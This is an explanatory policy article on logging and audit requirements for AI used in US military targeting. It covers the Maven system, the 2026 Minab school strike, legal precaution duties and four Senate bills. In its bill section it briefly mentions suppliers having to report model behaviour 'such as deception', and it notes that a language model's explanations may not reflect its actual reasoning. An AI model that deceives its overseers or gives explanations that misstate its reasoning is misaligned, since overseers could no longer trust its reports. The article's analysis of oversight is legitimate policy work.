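# Logging requirements for military AI and what they cost commanders

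## How AI enters a decision to use force, and what a log of it contains

Logging requirements for military AI oblige armed forces to record what an AI system produced during an operation and what people did with it. They mostly concern targeting, which means deciding whether to attack, what to attack and with which weapon. Armed forces kept records of targeting long before they used software for it. Several bills before the US Congress in 2026 would require them to record the software's part in it too.

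Militaries turned to AI for targeting largely because their sensors collect more data than their staff can review. Joseph Votel, a retired general, led US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, from 2016 to 2019. He told the military news site Task & Purpose that his command was often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts.

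### The targeting cycle and where AI acts

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, though their manuals divide it into different phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders first set the goals. Staff then identify targets, put them on lists and work out the best means of attacking each one. In the third phase, mission execution, forces locate the target and attack it, and in the fourth they assess what the attack achieved. The phases overlap and loop back, so a strike in the third phase can originate in the first or second.

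AI has little role in the goal-setting phase. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use there mostly aspirational, apart from the indirect influence of wargaming software.

Most of the activity is in target identification. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with the search for objects in drone video. Much of what outsiders know about how the system works comes from public demonstrations, interviews and Palantir's own documents. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, brings these sources together.

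First, computer-vision models scan live satellite or drone video for objects and mark each potential target on the user's screen with a yellow box and a label for a human analyst to review. The platform also combines reports from other sources, such as radar, intercepted signals and documents, on a single map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

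Software can then nominate a person as a possible target because data on that person's habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. Blanchard and Bruun describe this use as reportedly under way. Software can also rank candidates by priority. Maven includes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a former technology chief of the programme has described such models taking in thousands of detections and finding patterns over time.

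The user then picks a target, and the platform proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The use of AI to estimate civilian harm is less settled. Blanchard and Bruun cite commentators who suggest that AI could improve these estimates by mapping critical infrastructure. The technology news site The Decoder relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system also applies automated reasoning to the legal grounds for a strike.

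During mission execution, AI can track a target that people have already chosen. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a listed person reaches a given place. Maven's users can order a strike from the same screen where they found the target, then watch its effects. In the assessment phase that follows, software can help estimate damage and draft after-action reports.

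Software may therefore have processed a target four or five times before a commander sees it, with each step using the output of the one before. A wrong label in the video carries over into the ranking, the choice of weapon and the estimate of who else is nearby. A log that begins at the commander's approval can't show where such an error was introduced.

### Who does what in a targeting cell

The staff who do this work form a targeting cell, either in one room or across a network. Titles and staff numbers vary between countries and levels of command, but four roles recur.

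The operator runs the software or the sensor, selects a candidate target and passes it on. The analyst checks whether the object is labelled correctly by looking at the imagery and comparing it with other intelligence. The legal adviser, usually a military lawyer, advises whether the attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, including whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to approve the strike and answers for the decision.

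AI allows far fewer people to run such a cell. CSIS cites an assessment of the US 18th Airborne Corps in its 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 staff. The comparison deserves some caution because it sets an exercise against a war. Smaller cells make the platform's own records more important. A staff of 2,000 leaves messages, printouts and memories in many places, but 20 people do most of their work through one platform with few witnesses, so whatever the platform does not keep may exist nowhere else.

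### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven's users and makers describe it as an AI decision-support system, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes targets or courses of action for a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. US policy makes much the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon's definitions depend on the human operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Some people count even landmines as autonomous weapons.

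A decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on its output, so a person decides on each target, and a log can record who decided, when, and what they decided. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance on the type of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. The last human action in the log may therefore be activating the weapon, possibly hours before the strike. Any data about the particular target has to come from the weapon's own sensors and memory. A drone that explodes on impact destroys that memory, so the data survives only if the drone has already transmitted it.

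Some weapons can fire either on an operator's decision or on their own. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. Unless a Patriot battery's log records the mode and when it changed, a reader cannot tell from the log whether a person decided to fire.

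A recorded approval also does not prove that anyone exercised judgement. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people may over-rely on a decision-support system until they passively approve its recommendations. The log would still contain a human approval for every target and would appear to be in order. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the most capable software, which fuses sensor data and selects targets, is now a weapon system in its own right.

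### The scale of use in the 2026 campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States, alongside Israeli forces, began Operation Epic Fury, an air and naval campaign against Iran. Press accounts soon reported that American forces had struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had used AI to do it. Official statements support both claims, though some statements support only one.

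The number comes from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. About 57 hours into the operation, he told reporters that it had struck "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours", according to the transcript in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, not including Israel's strikes, which he counted separately. But Caine did not mention AI in his prepared remarks, and he said the target set was the product of months, and in some cases years, of planning. The average therefore doesn't measure how quickly targets were found, checked and approved.

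On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, confirmed in a video that AI tools helped his forces to sift data, and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no system. The firmest official account of Maven's part is from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the same total as of 6 April, the 38th day of the operation.

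None of these officials said what share of targets software had first suggested. According to The Decoder's summary, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Post for a stronger claim, that CENTCOM used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The official statements don't confirm that claim, because they establish that Maven supported the campaign as a whole but not what it did for any given target. Claude was one component of the larger platform, as Defense One (2026) stressed when reports conflated the two.

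Claims about speed need similar care. Stanley wrote that the tools had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later that the time to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may both be true of different steps. A search through data can take seconds, while a decision that includes an analyst, a lawyer and a commander presumably takes longer. Time-stamped log entries for each step would show which steps had become faster and how long the people involved had for theirs.

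The number of users has also grown quickly. Stanley put it at over 50,000 in May, and by September a Pentagon official put it above 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### Logs and audit trails

A log is a time-stamped record of events, made by a system or a person during an operation. An audit trail is a set of linked log entries from which someone who was not there can reconstruct a decision. A headquarters can have many logs but no audit trail if nothing links the entries in one log to those in another. The following invented example has three entries, linked by the target number.

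| Time (UTC) | Entered by | Entry for target T-0412 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:41:07 | Detection software, version 3.2 | Labels object "missile launcher", confidence 0.87, from drone video D-17 and radar track R-88; ranks it 3rd of 11 candidates |
| 09:43:52 | Analyst 2 | Confirms label against satellite image S-203, taken at 06:10 the same day |
| 09:49:30 | Commander | Approves strike after legal advice L-0412; chooses weapon option 2 of 3 |

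Ordinary military records would cover the second and third lines reasonably well. Radio logs, written strike approvals and video from aircraft and weapons all predate AI, as do formal procedures for choosing targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 230-page Pentagon manual from 2016 on how to identify and approve targets. The first line is new. Its nearest predecessor was an analyst's report, and an investigator could go back and question the analyst. Investigators have no dependable way to question software, so the record has to include some information that nobody needed to write down before.

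One item in the log is the model version. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, and that in May the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks. A reviewer who runs the current model on last spring's imagery may therefore be testing a different system from the one the cell used.

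The inputs and their dates matter too, because a model can process old data correctly and still produce a misleading result. Outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, was probably behind the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, according to later reporting summarised in Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*

The confidence score is the number a model attaches to its own output. A reviewer can take a score of 0.87 to mean that the model is right 87 percent of the time only if tests in similar conditions have shown this, so the reviewer also needs the test results for that version of the model.

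The last addition is the set of alternatives the user never saw. In the example, the software ranked eleven candidates, but the screen may have shown only five. Blanchard and Bruun observe that such ranking affects which targets people look at in the first place. An analyst cannot reject an option that never appeared, or describe it later to an investigator, so only the system can record it.

How useful these items are to a reviewer depends on the kind of output. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, separates tasks such as identifying an enemy vehicle, where people can in principle check the answer, from plans and predictions of enemy intent, whose correctness may still be disputed after the event. He notes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available. If the software labels an object "missile launcher", a reviewer can use the log to compare that label with what was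 really there. A ranking or a recommended course of action may have no right answer, so the reviewer has to judge whether it was reasonable to act on it at the time. That judgement depends much more on the inputs and the discarded alternatives than on the score.

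## What investigators and commanders need the record for

No force can record everything its software and staff do, so someone has to decide in advance which questions people must be able to answer from the record. A prosecutor looks for a broken rule, an engineer for a failed component, and a commander under suspicion for proof that the decision was sound given the information available. Entries that help one of them may be useless to the others.

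### The questions and the duties behind them

The easiest question is who authorised the strike, though it can have several correct answers. One officer may have put a building on a target list, another approved the list and a third ordered the launch, sometimes years apart. If the log names only the officer who ordered the launch, an investigator can't trace the strike back to the decision to list the building.

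It is harder to show that these people took the precautions the law requires. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies both to the people who plan an attack and to those who decide on it. They must take every feasible step to check that the target is not civilian, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the article as binding customary law.

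The word "feasible" ties the test to the time, staff and information available at that moment, so a reviewer needs to know both what the staff checked and what they could have checked. That includes which newer images existed, how long remained before launch, and how many other targets the same analyst had that day. The duty also covers planners, so the record has to start at the planning stage. Article 52 requires a school to be presumed civilian in cases of doubt, so the record should include any doubt that someone raised and then dropped, as well as the final label.

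Investigators may also ask what a superior knew. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a military commander can be liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control. The commander must have known of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. The test for civilian superiors is narrower, because they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security gives only this narrower test when it discusses commanders, which understates their exposure to liability. The useful log entries for deciding whether a commander "should have known" are the reports and warnings sent to the commander, with the time each one arrived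 and whether anyone opened it.

However, Article 28 covers few targeting errors. It presupposes a crime by subordinates, and the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent, so an honest mistake, even a careless one, normally falls outside it. The United States is also not a party to the statute. Just Security finds a closer fit in Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove an intention to hit a school, but does have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is difficult without log entries that include names.

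A credible allegation is enough to require states to investigate such cases, even if no one admits fault. Just Security traces this duty to customary law and to Pentagon rules, which require the armed forces to report and investigate possible violations of the law of war.

An investigator then has to separate several kinds of fault. Suppose the "missile launcher" in the invented log of target T-0412 turns out to have been a water truck. The drone video may have been a day old, which is a data fault. The software may have mislabelled current video, which is a model fault. The software may have marked the label as doubtful in a panel that the analyst's screen layout hid, which is an interface fault. Or the analyst may have read the mark and confirmed the label anyway. All four lead to the same strike but need different repairs. To tell them apart, the investigator needs the input with its date,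 the output with the software version, what the screen displayed, and what the user did next.

Engineers and trainers who want to prevent a repeat need records of many ordinary cases as well as the bad one, because they can't tell from a single strike whether analysts skip a warning once a year or forty times a day. They need the information while the campaign is still going on but seldom need names, whereas a prosecutor needs names and can wait. The two purposes conflict because people who expect punishment have good reason to say little to the engineers and trainers.

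The same entries that commanders may fear as evidence for the prosecution can also clear them, and may be the best evidence they have. According to Just Security, American practice accepts an attack if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. An officer who can produce that morning's image, the lawyer's advice and a record showing no warnings has a defence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

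### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, at least one American missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with children inside. AP (2026) reports that the London monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the CNN reporter Zachary Cohen repeats that count without endorsing it.

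The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was a lawful target, and its building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images described in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016. In December 2025, two months before the strike, dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing.

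American target data did not reflect these changes. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) in July, 25 senators summarised later reporting on how the data had stayed out of date. An analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but had entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the database planners draw their targets from. Staff reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database.

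The planners may have had another chance to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that commanders did not want to hold up the target lists at the start of the war.

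Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, because the official inquiries have published very little. Within a week of the strike the military finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, its standard check of what a weapon hit, and these pointed to American responsibility. Cohen's sources say that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told him that a separate investigation, under a general from outside CENTCOM, was supposed to take its place. That general submitted an initial report in April. In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after 3 November at the earliest, although they had been nearly finished for months.

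Congress also heard testimony on AI targeting on 16 September. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because the software shortens the time a person has to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was general and doesn't establish what went wrong at Minab.

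### Whether AI or old intelligence was at fault

People suspected AI within days of the strike, but in March former officers and people familiar with the campaign told the news site Semafor that human analysts were to blame. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they reasoned that the base was a fixed site, probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software that compares old and new images might have caught the change that people missed, and that outsiders don't know whether anyone requested such a comparison.

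By September the account had shifted somewhat. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the unreleased review. They named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The headline overstates their account by naming only AI.

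The March and September accounts are compatible, because staff can start from a wrong label in a database and also trust software to have checked it. Just Security raised this possibility in March, suggesting that Maven or a similar tool may have carried the DIA's old classification into the strike plan and made it look analytically sound. The model would then have worked as designed, and the fault would lie in the data and in the people who mistook its output for verification. AI tools may also never have processed the building, since the accounts of Maven and Claude in this war concern the campaign as a whole. Public evidence supports stale data as a main cause but does not establish what part, if any, AI played.

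### Which entries would have settled which question

Most of the disputed points are ones that a linked set of entries could resolve.

| Disputed point | Reported so far | Entries that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who put the building on the strike list | CENTCOM officers, using DIA data | Name and time for each nomination, review and approval |
| Whether planners used an old picture or an old label | "Outdated intelligence" | Identifier and date of each image opened; date of the label's last check |
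| Who knew of the 2019 remark | It sat in an unconnected tool | Every opening of the remark; a link from it to the target number |
| Who bypassed the alerts | Senior commanders, for "expediency" | Time of each alert, its recipient, the response and the reason given |
| Whether AI proposed, ranked or checked the target | Sources differ | Origin of the nomination; each software step with version and output |
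| Whether anyone reassessed between impacts | Two missiles or three | Launch times, aim points, impact times, any video that staff watched |

The entry on images helps investigators tell whether an error came from an outdated picture or from how the picture was labeled or read. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery in use was seven years old. Such images would date from about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared. If that is right, the picture already showed a separate building, and the error was in a label that nobody revisited or in how someone read the picture. If the planners had used an image taken before 2016, the image itself would have been out of date, which is the only one of these problems that buying newer imagery would fix.

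An investigator would also need the alerts for every target on the list, because the Minab file alone can't show how common its alert was. Reed quotes a law professor who points out that intelligence on many of the Iranian targets was more than a decade old, so most of the list may have carried the same alert. If it did, users had little reason to single out the one for Minab, and the alert's design is partly to blame. If only a few targets carried it, the people who clicked past it are much harder to excuse.

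Published accounts disagree on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security counts three, with enough time after the first for the principal to move pupils into a prayer room and telephone parents. AP reports that the school telephoned parents before any missile landed there, and does not settle the number. Erfan gives two for the school and its grounds. The sequence matters legally because the duty to suspend the attack applied if someone saw what the first missile had hit and could still have stopped the rest. The ship that fired the missiles presumably has the launch times.

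Some questions would remain in dispute even with all these entries. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything, and a defender of the planners could say there was no time to recheck every target before the war began. The long planning that General Caine described weakens that defence. A log would show how many targets the analysts rechecked, in what order, and how close they came to rechecking Minab. Whether the people who set the schedule should have given them more time would still be a matter of judgement.

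Minab is also weak support for the idea that better records prevent disasters. The military had an analyst's written remark about the school in 2019 and, if CNN's sources are right, a platform that alerted users to the age of its data. This information either didn't reach the people who decided or didn't change their minds. A log confined to the targeting platform would not have contained the analyst's remark, which was in another system.

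### Why a log alone does not produce accountability

No one can be held accountable for a strike unless someone outside the chain of command has the right to see the record and what it shows has consequences. Neither has happened in the Minab case. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March about the extent of AI use in the strikes, Albergotti notes. The senators who wrote in July asked for the complete, unredacted investigation within a week, but the Pentagon was still withholding it in October. Access was also restricted within the military. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

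People who produce unwelcome findings may also suffer for them. Cohen recalls that a 2025 DIA assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources linked that episode to the missing third-stage review of Minab, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat. Better entries in Maven would not have removed that motive for avoiding a review.

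An earlier error supports the sceptics. In August 2021 an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul, and AP points out that the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The difference from Minab probably has more to do with leaders' willingness to accept responsibility than with the quality of their records. Even after the Kabul admission, the Pentagon announced that December that it would discipline no one.

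A log can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. She argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the controls and automation they were using.

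Targeting software can easily produce the same effect, because the approval is the clearest entry in the log, with one name, one time and one action. Evidence of other causes is found elsewhere, in budgets, contracts and meetings. At Minab, those causes may include the decision not to connect intelligence tools to the target database, and staff cuts at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A former branch chief there told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Just Security notes that a legal adviser who relied on the DIA's outdated classification would also have missed the error, and calls the failure systemic. Yet the offence it considers most realistic, dereliction of duty, requires a specific individual and applies only to people in uniform. A prosecutor with a log of approvals would identify an officer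 much sooner than a contractor or a budget official.

Defenders of logging can fairly reply that when records are missing, blame falls on whoever is least able to deflect it, or on no one. Trump first attributed the Minab strike to Iran, and in July he told Fox News, in remarks Cohen quotes, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". A complete set of time-stamped entries would make that position harder to maintain. Such entries can also move responsibility up the chain of command. If the alerts went to senior commanders, as CNN's sources say, a record of who received them would protect the junior officer who only typed in the coordinates.

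Whether the approving officer becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures that began elsewhere, therefore depends partly on what the log covers. A log that starts at the approval makes the officer easy to scapegoat. Adding the age of the data, the alerts, the workload and the time allowed gives the officer evidence to cite in their defence. The log also needs evidence of whether the officer really exercised judgement. Even a fuller log is only a partial answer, because no targeting log will contain the reasons for a staff cut. Investigators must be able to request documents about such decisions separately.

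Records can also outlast the people who withhold them. A later Congress, court or inspector general can still read a log that today's leadership keeps closed, as long as nobody has deleted or altered it. But no later inquiry can recover what the software displayed if nobody saved it. Marijan asks for documentation that supports "independent review, not just internal record keeping". Commanders also have an interest in independent review, because an officer who objected to the old data in February can't prove it from a file that CENTCOM will not open.

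## What laws and military policies require to be logged

The published rules that bind armed forces today mostly require AI systems to be auditable, but rarely require a log of what a system did in a particular strike. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would require one, but they differ in a few phrases that determine how much a commander would have to record.

### Rules already in force

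Treaty law leaves the matter to states. Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions before an attack but has no clause on writing them down.

In the United States, the broadest record-keeping duty comes from the Federal Records Act, which requires the head of every agency, including the Pentagon, to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's decisions. Staff may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the national archivist. These rules cover strike approvals as well as routine decisions such as office leases. But the act doesn't list what software must store, so the Pentagon could argue that a ranking its software produced but didn't save was not a record.

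The Pentagon's AI rules start with five ethical principles from February 2020, including that AI should be "traceable". This means relevant staff should understand how a system was developed and how it operates, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". That list mostly concerns how engineers built the system. A programme office could meet it with good records of training data and testing, yet keep no record of what an analyst's screen showed at a given time.

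Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons and binds the military services and the combatant commands. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. This is again a requirement for the design, and the directive does not say which records to keep from each engagement.

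The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If the Pentagon classes Maven, the main US targeting platform, as decision-support software, the main US rule on autonomy in weapons does not apply to it. The rewrite ordered in June 2026 may change the 2023 text.

Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, is a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It is broader in that it covers the ministry's AI in general, not only weapons. It makes designated senior officers responsible for ethical risk and governs how teams develop, test and approve a system. The records it generates are therefore mostly design and risk documents.

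The European Union's AI Act has a much more exact logging rule, though not for armed forces. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end time of each use
- the database that the system searched
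- the input that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The EU AI Act normally requires suppliers and users to keep logs under their control for at least six months. Logs of this kind, kept for a target database instead of a face database, would resolve several of the disputed questions about Minab. But Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that buys a product with a civilian version may still receive the logging function, but the act does not require the army to switch it on.

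Two international efforts are less demanding. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a 2023 US initiative endorsed by more than 50 states, says military AI should have documentation that defence personnel can audit. It is not legally binding and closely follows the Pentagon's "traceable" principle. At the United Nations, states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their eleven guiding principles of 2019 call for accountability through a responsible human chain of command but do not require record-keeping. The talks concern weapons, so they largely leave out decision-support software.

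### Four Senate bills compared

Four proposals from Democratic senators in 2026 address the use of AI in force directly:

- Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June
- Mark Kelly's S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced on 4 June
- S. 4707, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, introduced by Chris Coons and Jack Reed on 8 June
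- Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act

All four place their duties on the Secretary of Defense, who would pass them down through regulations and orders. Only Gillibrand's bill also places duties on suppliers. Companies that provide the Pentagon with the most capable general-purpose models would have to report theft of a model or tampering with it within 72 hours, and previously undisclosed behaviour such as deception within seven days.

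| | Kelly | Schiff | Gillibrand | Coons–Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and any Pentagon "artificial intelligence capability" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets | AI that supports lethal targeting; autonomous weapons; other high-risk uses | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities |
| Records required | Relevant target selection data, decision logic, operator actions | The same three items, plus the accountable commander | Mechanisms for logging, audit and retention; contents not listed | No clause on records of engagements |
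| Qualifier | "To the maximum extent practicable" | None | "As appropriate to the application" | Not applicable |
| Main exceptions | None specific to records | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms, some interceptors, tools that only identify targets | Controlled testing and training | Supervised interceptors, unarmed platforms, mines and others |
| If records are missing | No stated penalty | The Pentagon must stop using the system | No approval to deploy | Not applicable |

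The Coons–Reed bill has no records clause, which is easy to miss because much of its language comes from the 2020 principles. Like the traceable principle, it requires the Pentagon to promote "an appropriate understanding of the technology", but it omits that principle's call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The bill does provide for collecting system data after initial testing, as the Pentagon's head of operational testing directs, but this data would help engineers more than someone investigating a strike.

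### What "practicable" would excuse

Kelly's bill and Schiff's bill use nearly the same words for what to record and why. Both require records good enough for a review after the engagement. The main difference is that Kelly's requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

There is a good argument for that phrase, because a small attack drone may have little storage, no link home and no memory left after impact. An absolute duty to keep logs could ground a weapon that is more precise than the alternative just because it can't send back its data. But a headquarters platform has power, storage and a network, so the Pentagon would struggle to show that saving the eleven candidates in the T-0412 example was impracticable.

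Kelly's bill doesn't specify who decides what is practicable, or require that person to record the reason. A programme manager short of money and a commander facing jamming could both claim that logging was impracticable, and a reviewer might later find missing data with no explanation. Requiring a dated, signed explanation for each type of record left out would fix most of this weakness with little extra work.

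The phrase also applies to all six of the bill's design requirements, including the one that systems operate consistently with the law of armed conflict, even though other law makes that duty unconditional. The three requirements on supervision, intervention and manual control are further limited by the phrase "when appropriate given system design". The records requirement does not have this second limit, so a designer could not avoid it merely by choosing a weapon that nobody supervises in flight.

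Schiff's bill has no such qualifier, and it sets a deadline for compliance. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would have another 180 days to review every covered system already in use. If the Secretary could not attest that a system met the design requirements, which include the records clause, the Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of it.

However, the same paragraph requires the Secretary to send Congress any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation". Another section requires regular reports on non-compliant systems that remain fielded. The bill does not explain how a system can be both shut down and in continued use. A commander with a badly logged but important weapon would need to know before the deadline whether it could stay in use, and the Pentagon's lawyers would probably favour the reading that kept it available.

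### The terms that neither bill defines

"Target selection data" is the clearest of the three items. In the T-0412 example it would include the drone video, the radar track and probably the satellite image. It could also include the ten candidates that the commander did not choose, though someone who reads the term narrowly might keep only the data on the target that was struck.

"Decision logic" is harder to record. Some weapons follow written rules, such as engaging an object above a certain speed on a certain heading, and an engineer can print those rules. The detector that labelled T-0412 a missile launcher is a neural network, which has no short list of rules to print. The Pentagon could satisfy the term cheaply by storing the software version and the confidence score. It could also keep a working copy of every version so that a reviewer can rerun the original input. The second option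 is far more useful but far more expensive, especially if the Pentagon replaces models as quickly as its strategy requires. With a language model, staff could save the instructions and the model's written explanation, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

The records clause in Kelly's bill covers "human operator actions" but leaves out commanders, perhaps by accident, since the bill elsewhere refers to "commanders and operators" as separate people. Read literally, the clause covers the operator's click that nominated a target but not the commander's approval. Ordinary military records would usually include that approval, but perhaps in another system with no link to the software's output. Neither bill's records clause mentions analysts or legal advisers.

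Schiff's bill requires the log to name a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. The Pentagon must hold this person accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. This seems to address the worry about moral crumple zones, because a junior officer could not be the only name in the file. But for a platform used across the Middle East, the designated commander could be the CENTCOM commander, whose name would appear beside thousands of targets and help an investigator very little. The name of the officer who approved the strike would be more useful, but the Pentagon would have to require it through its own rules.

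Even a generous reading of all three terms would not have covered the 2019 remark about the Minab school, because the analyst who wrote it was not operating a weapon. The clauses could much more easily be read to cover the platform's alerts about old data and the responses to those alerts.

### Software that only recommends

The bills also differ on whether they cover a platform like Maven. Gillibrand's bill covers one most clearly, because it classifies AI by use and lists "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence application, whether or not anyone calls the software a weapon. Kelly's bill probably covers the platform too, since it applies to any AI capability that the Pentagon operates. But it doesn't define that term, and its stated aim is human responsibility over the use of force, so officials could dispute how far it extends into early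 intelligence work.

Schiff's bill has the strictest record-keeping requirements, but its coverage of targeting software may be the weakest. It covers AI that creates, prioritises or recommends targets, as Maven appears to, only if the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, and it expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. It separately excludes a system whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets without further human involvement. A detector that only marks vehicles in drone video could therefore be exempt, even though errors can start at that stage.

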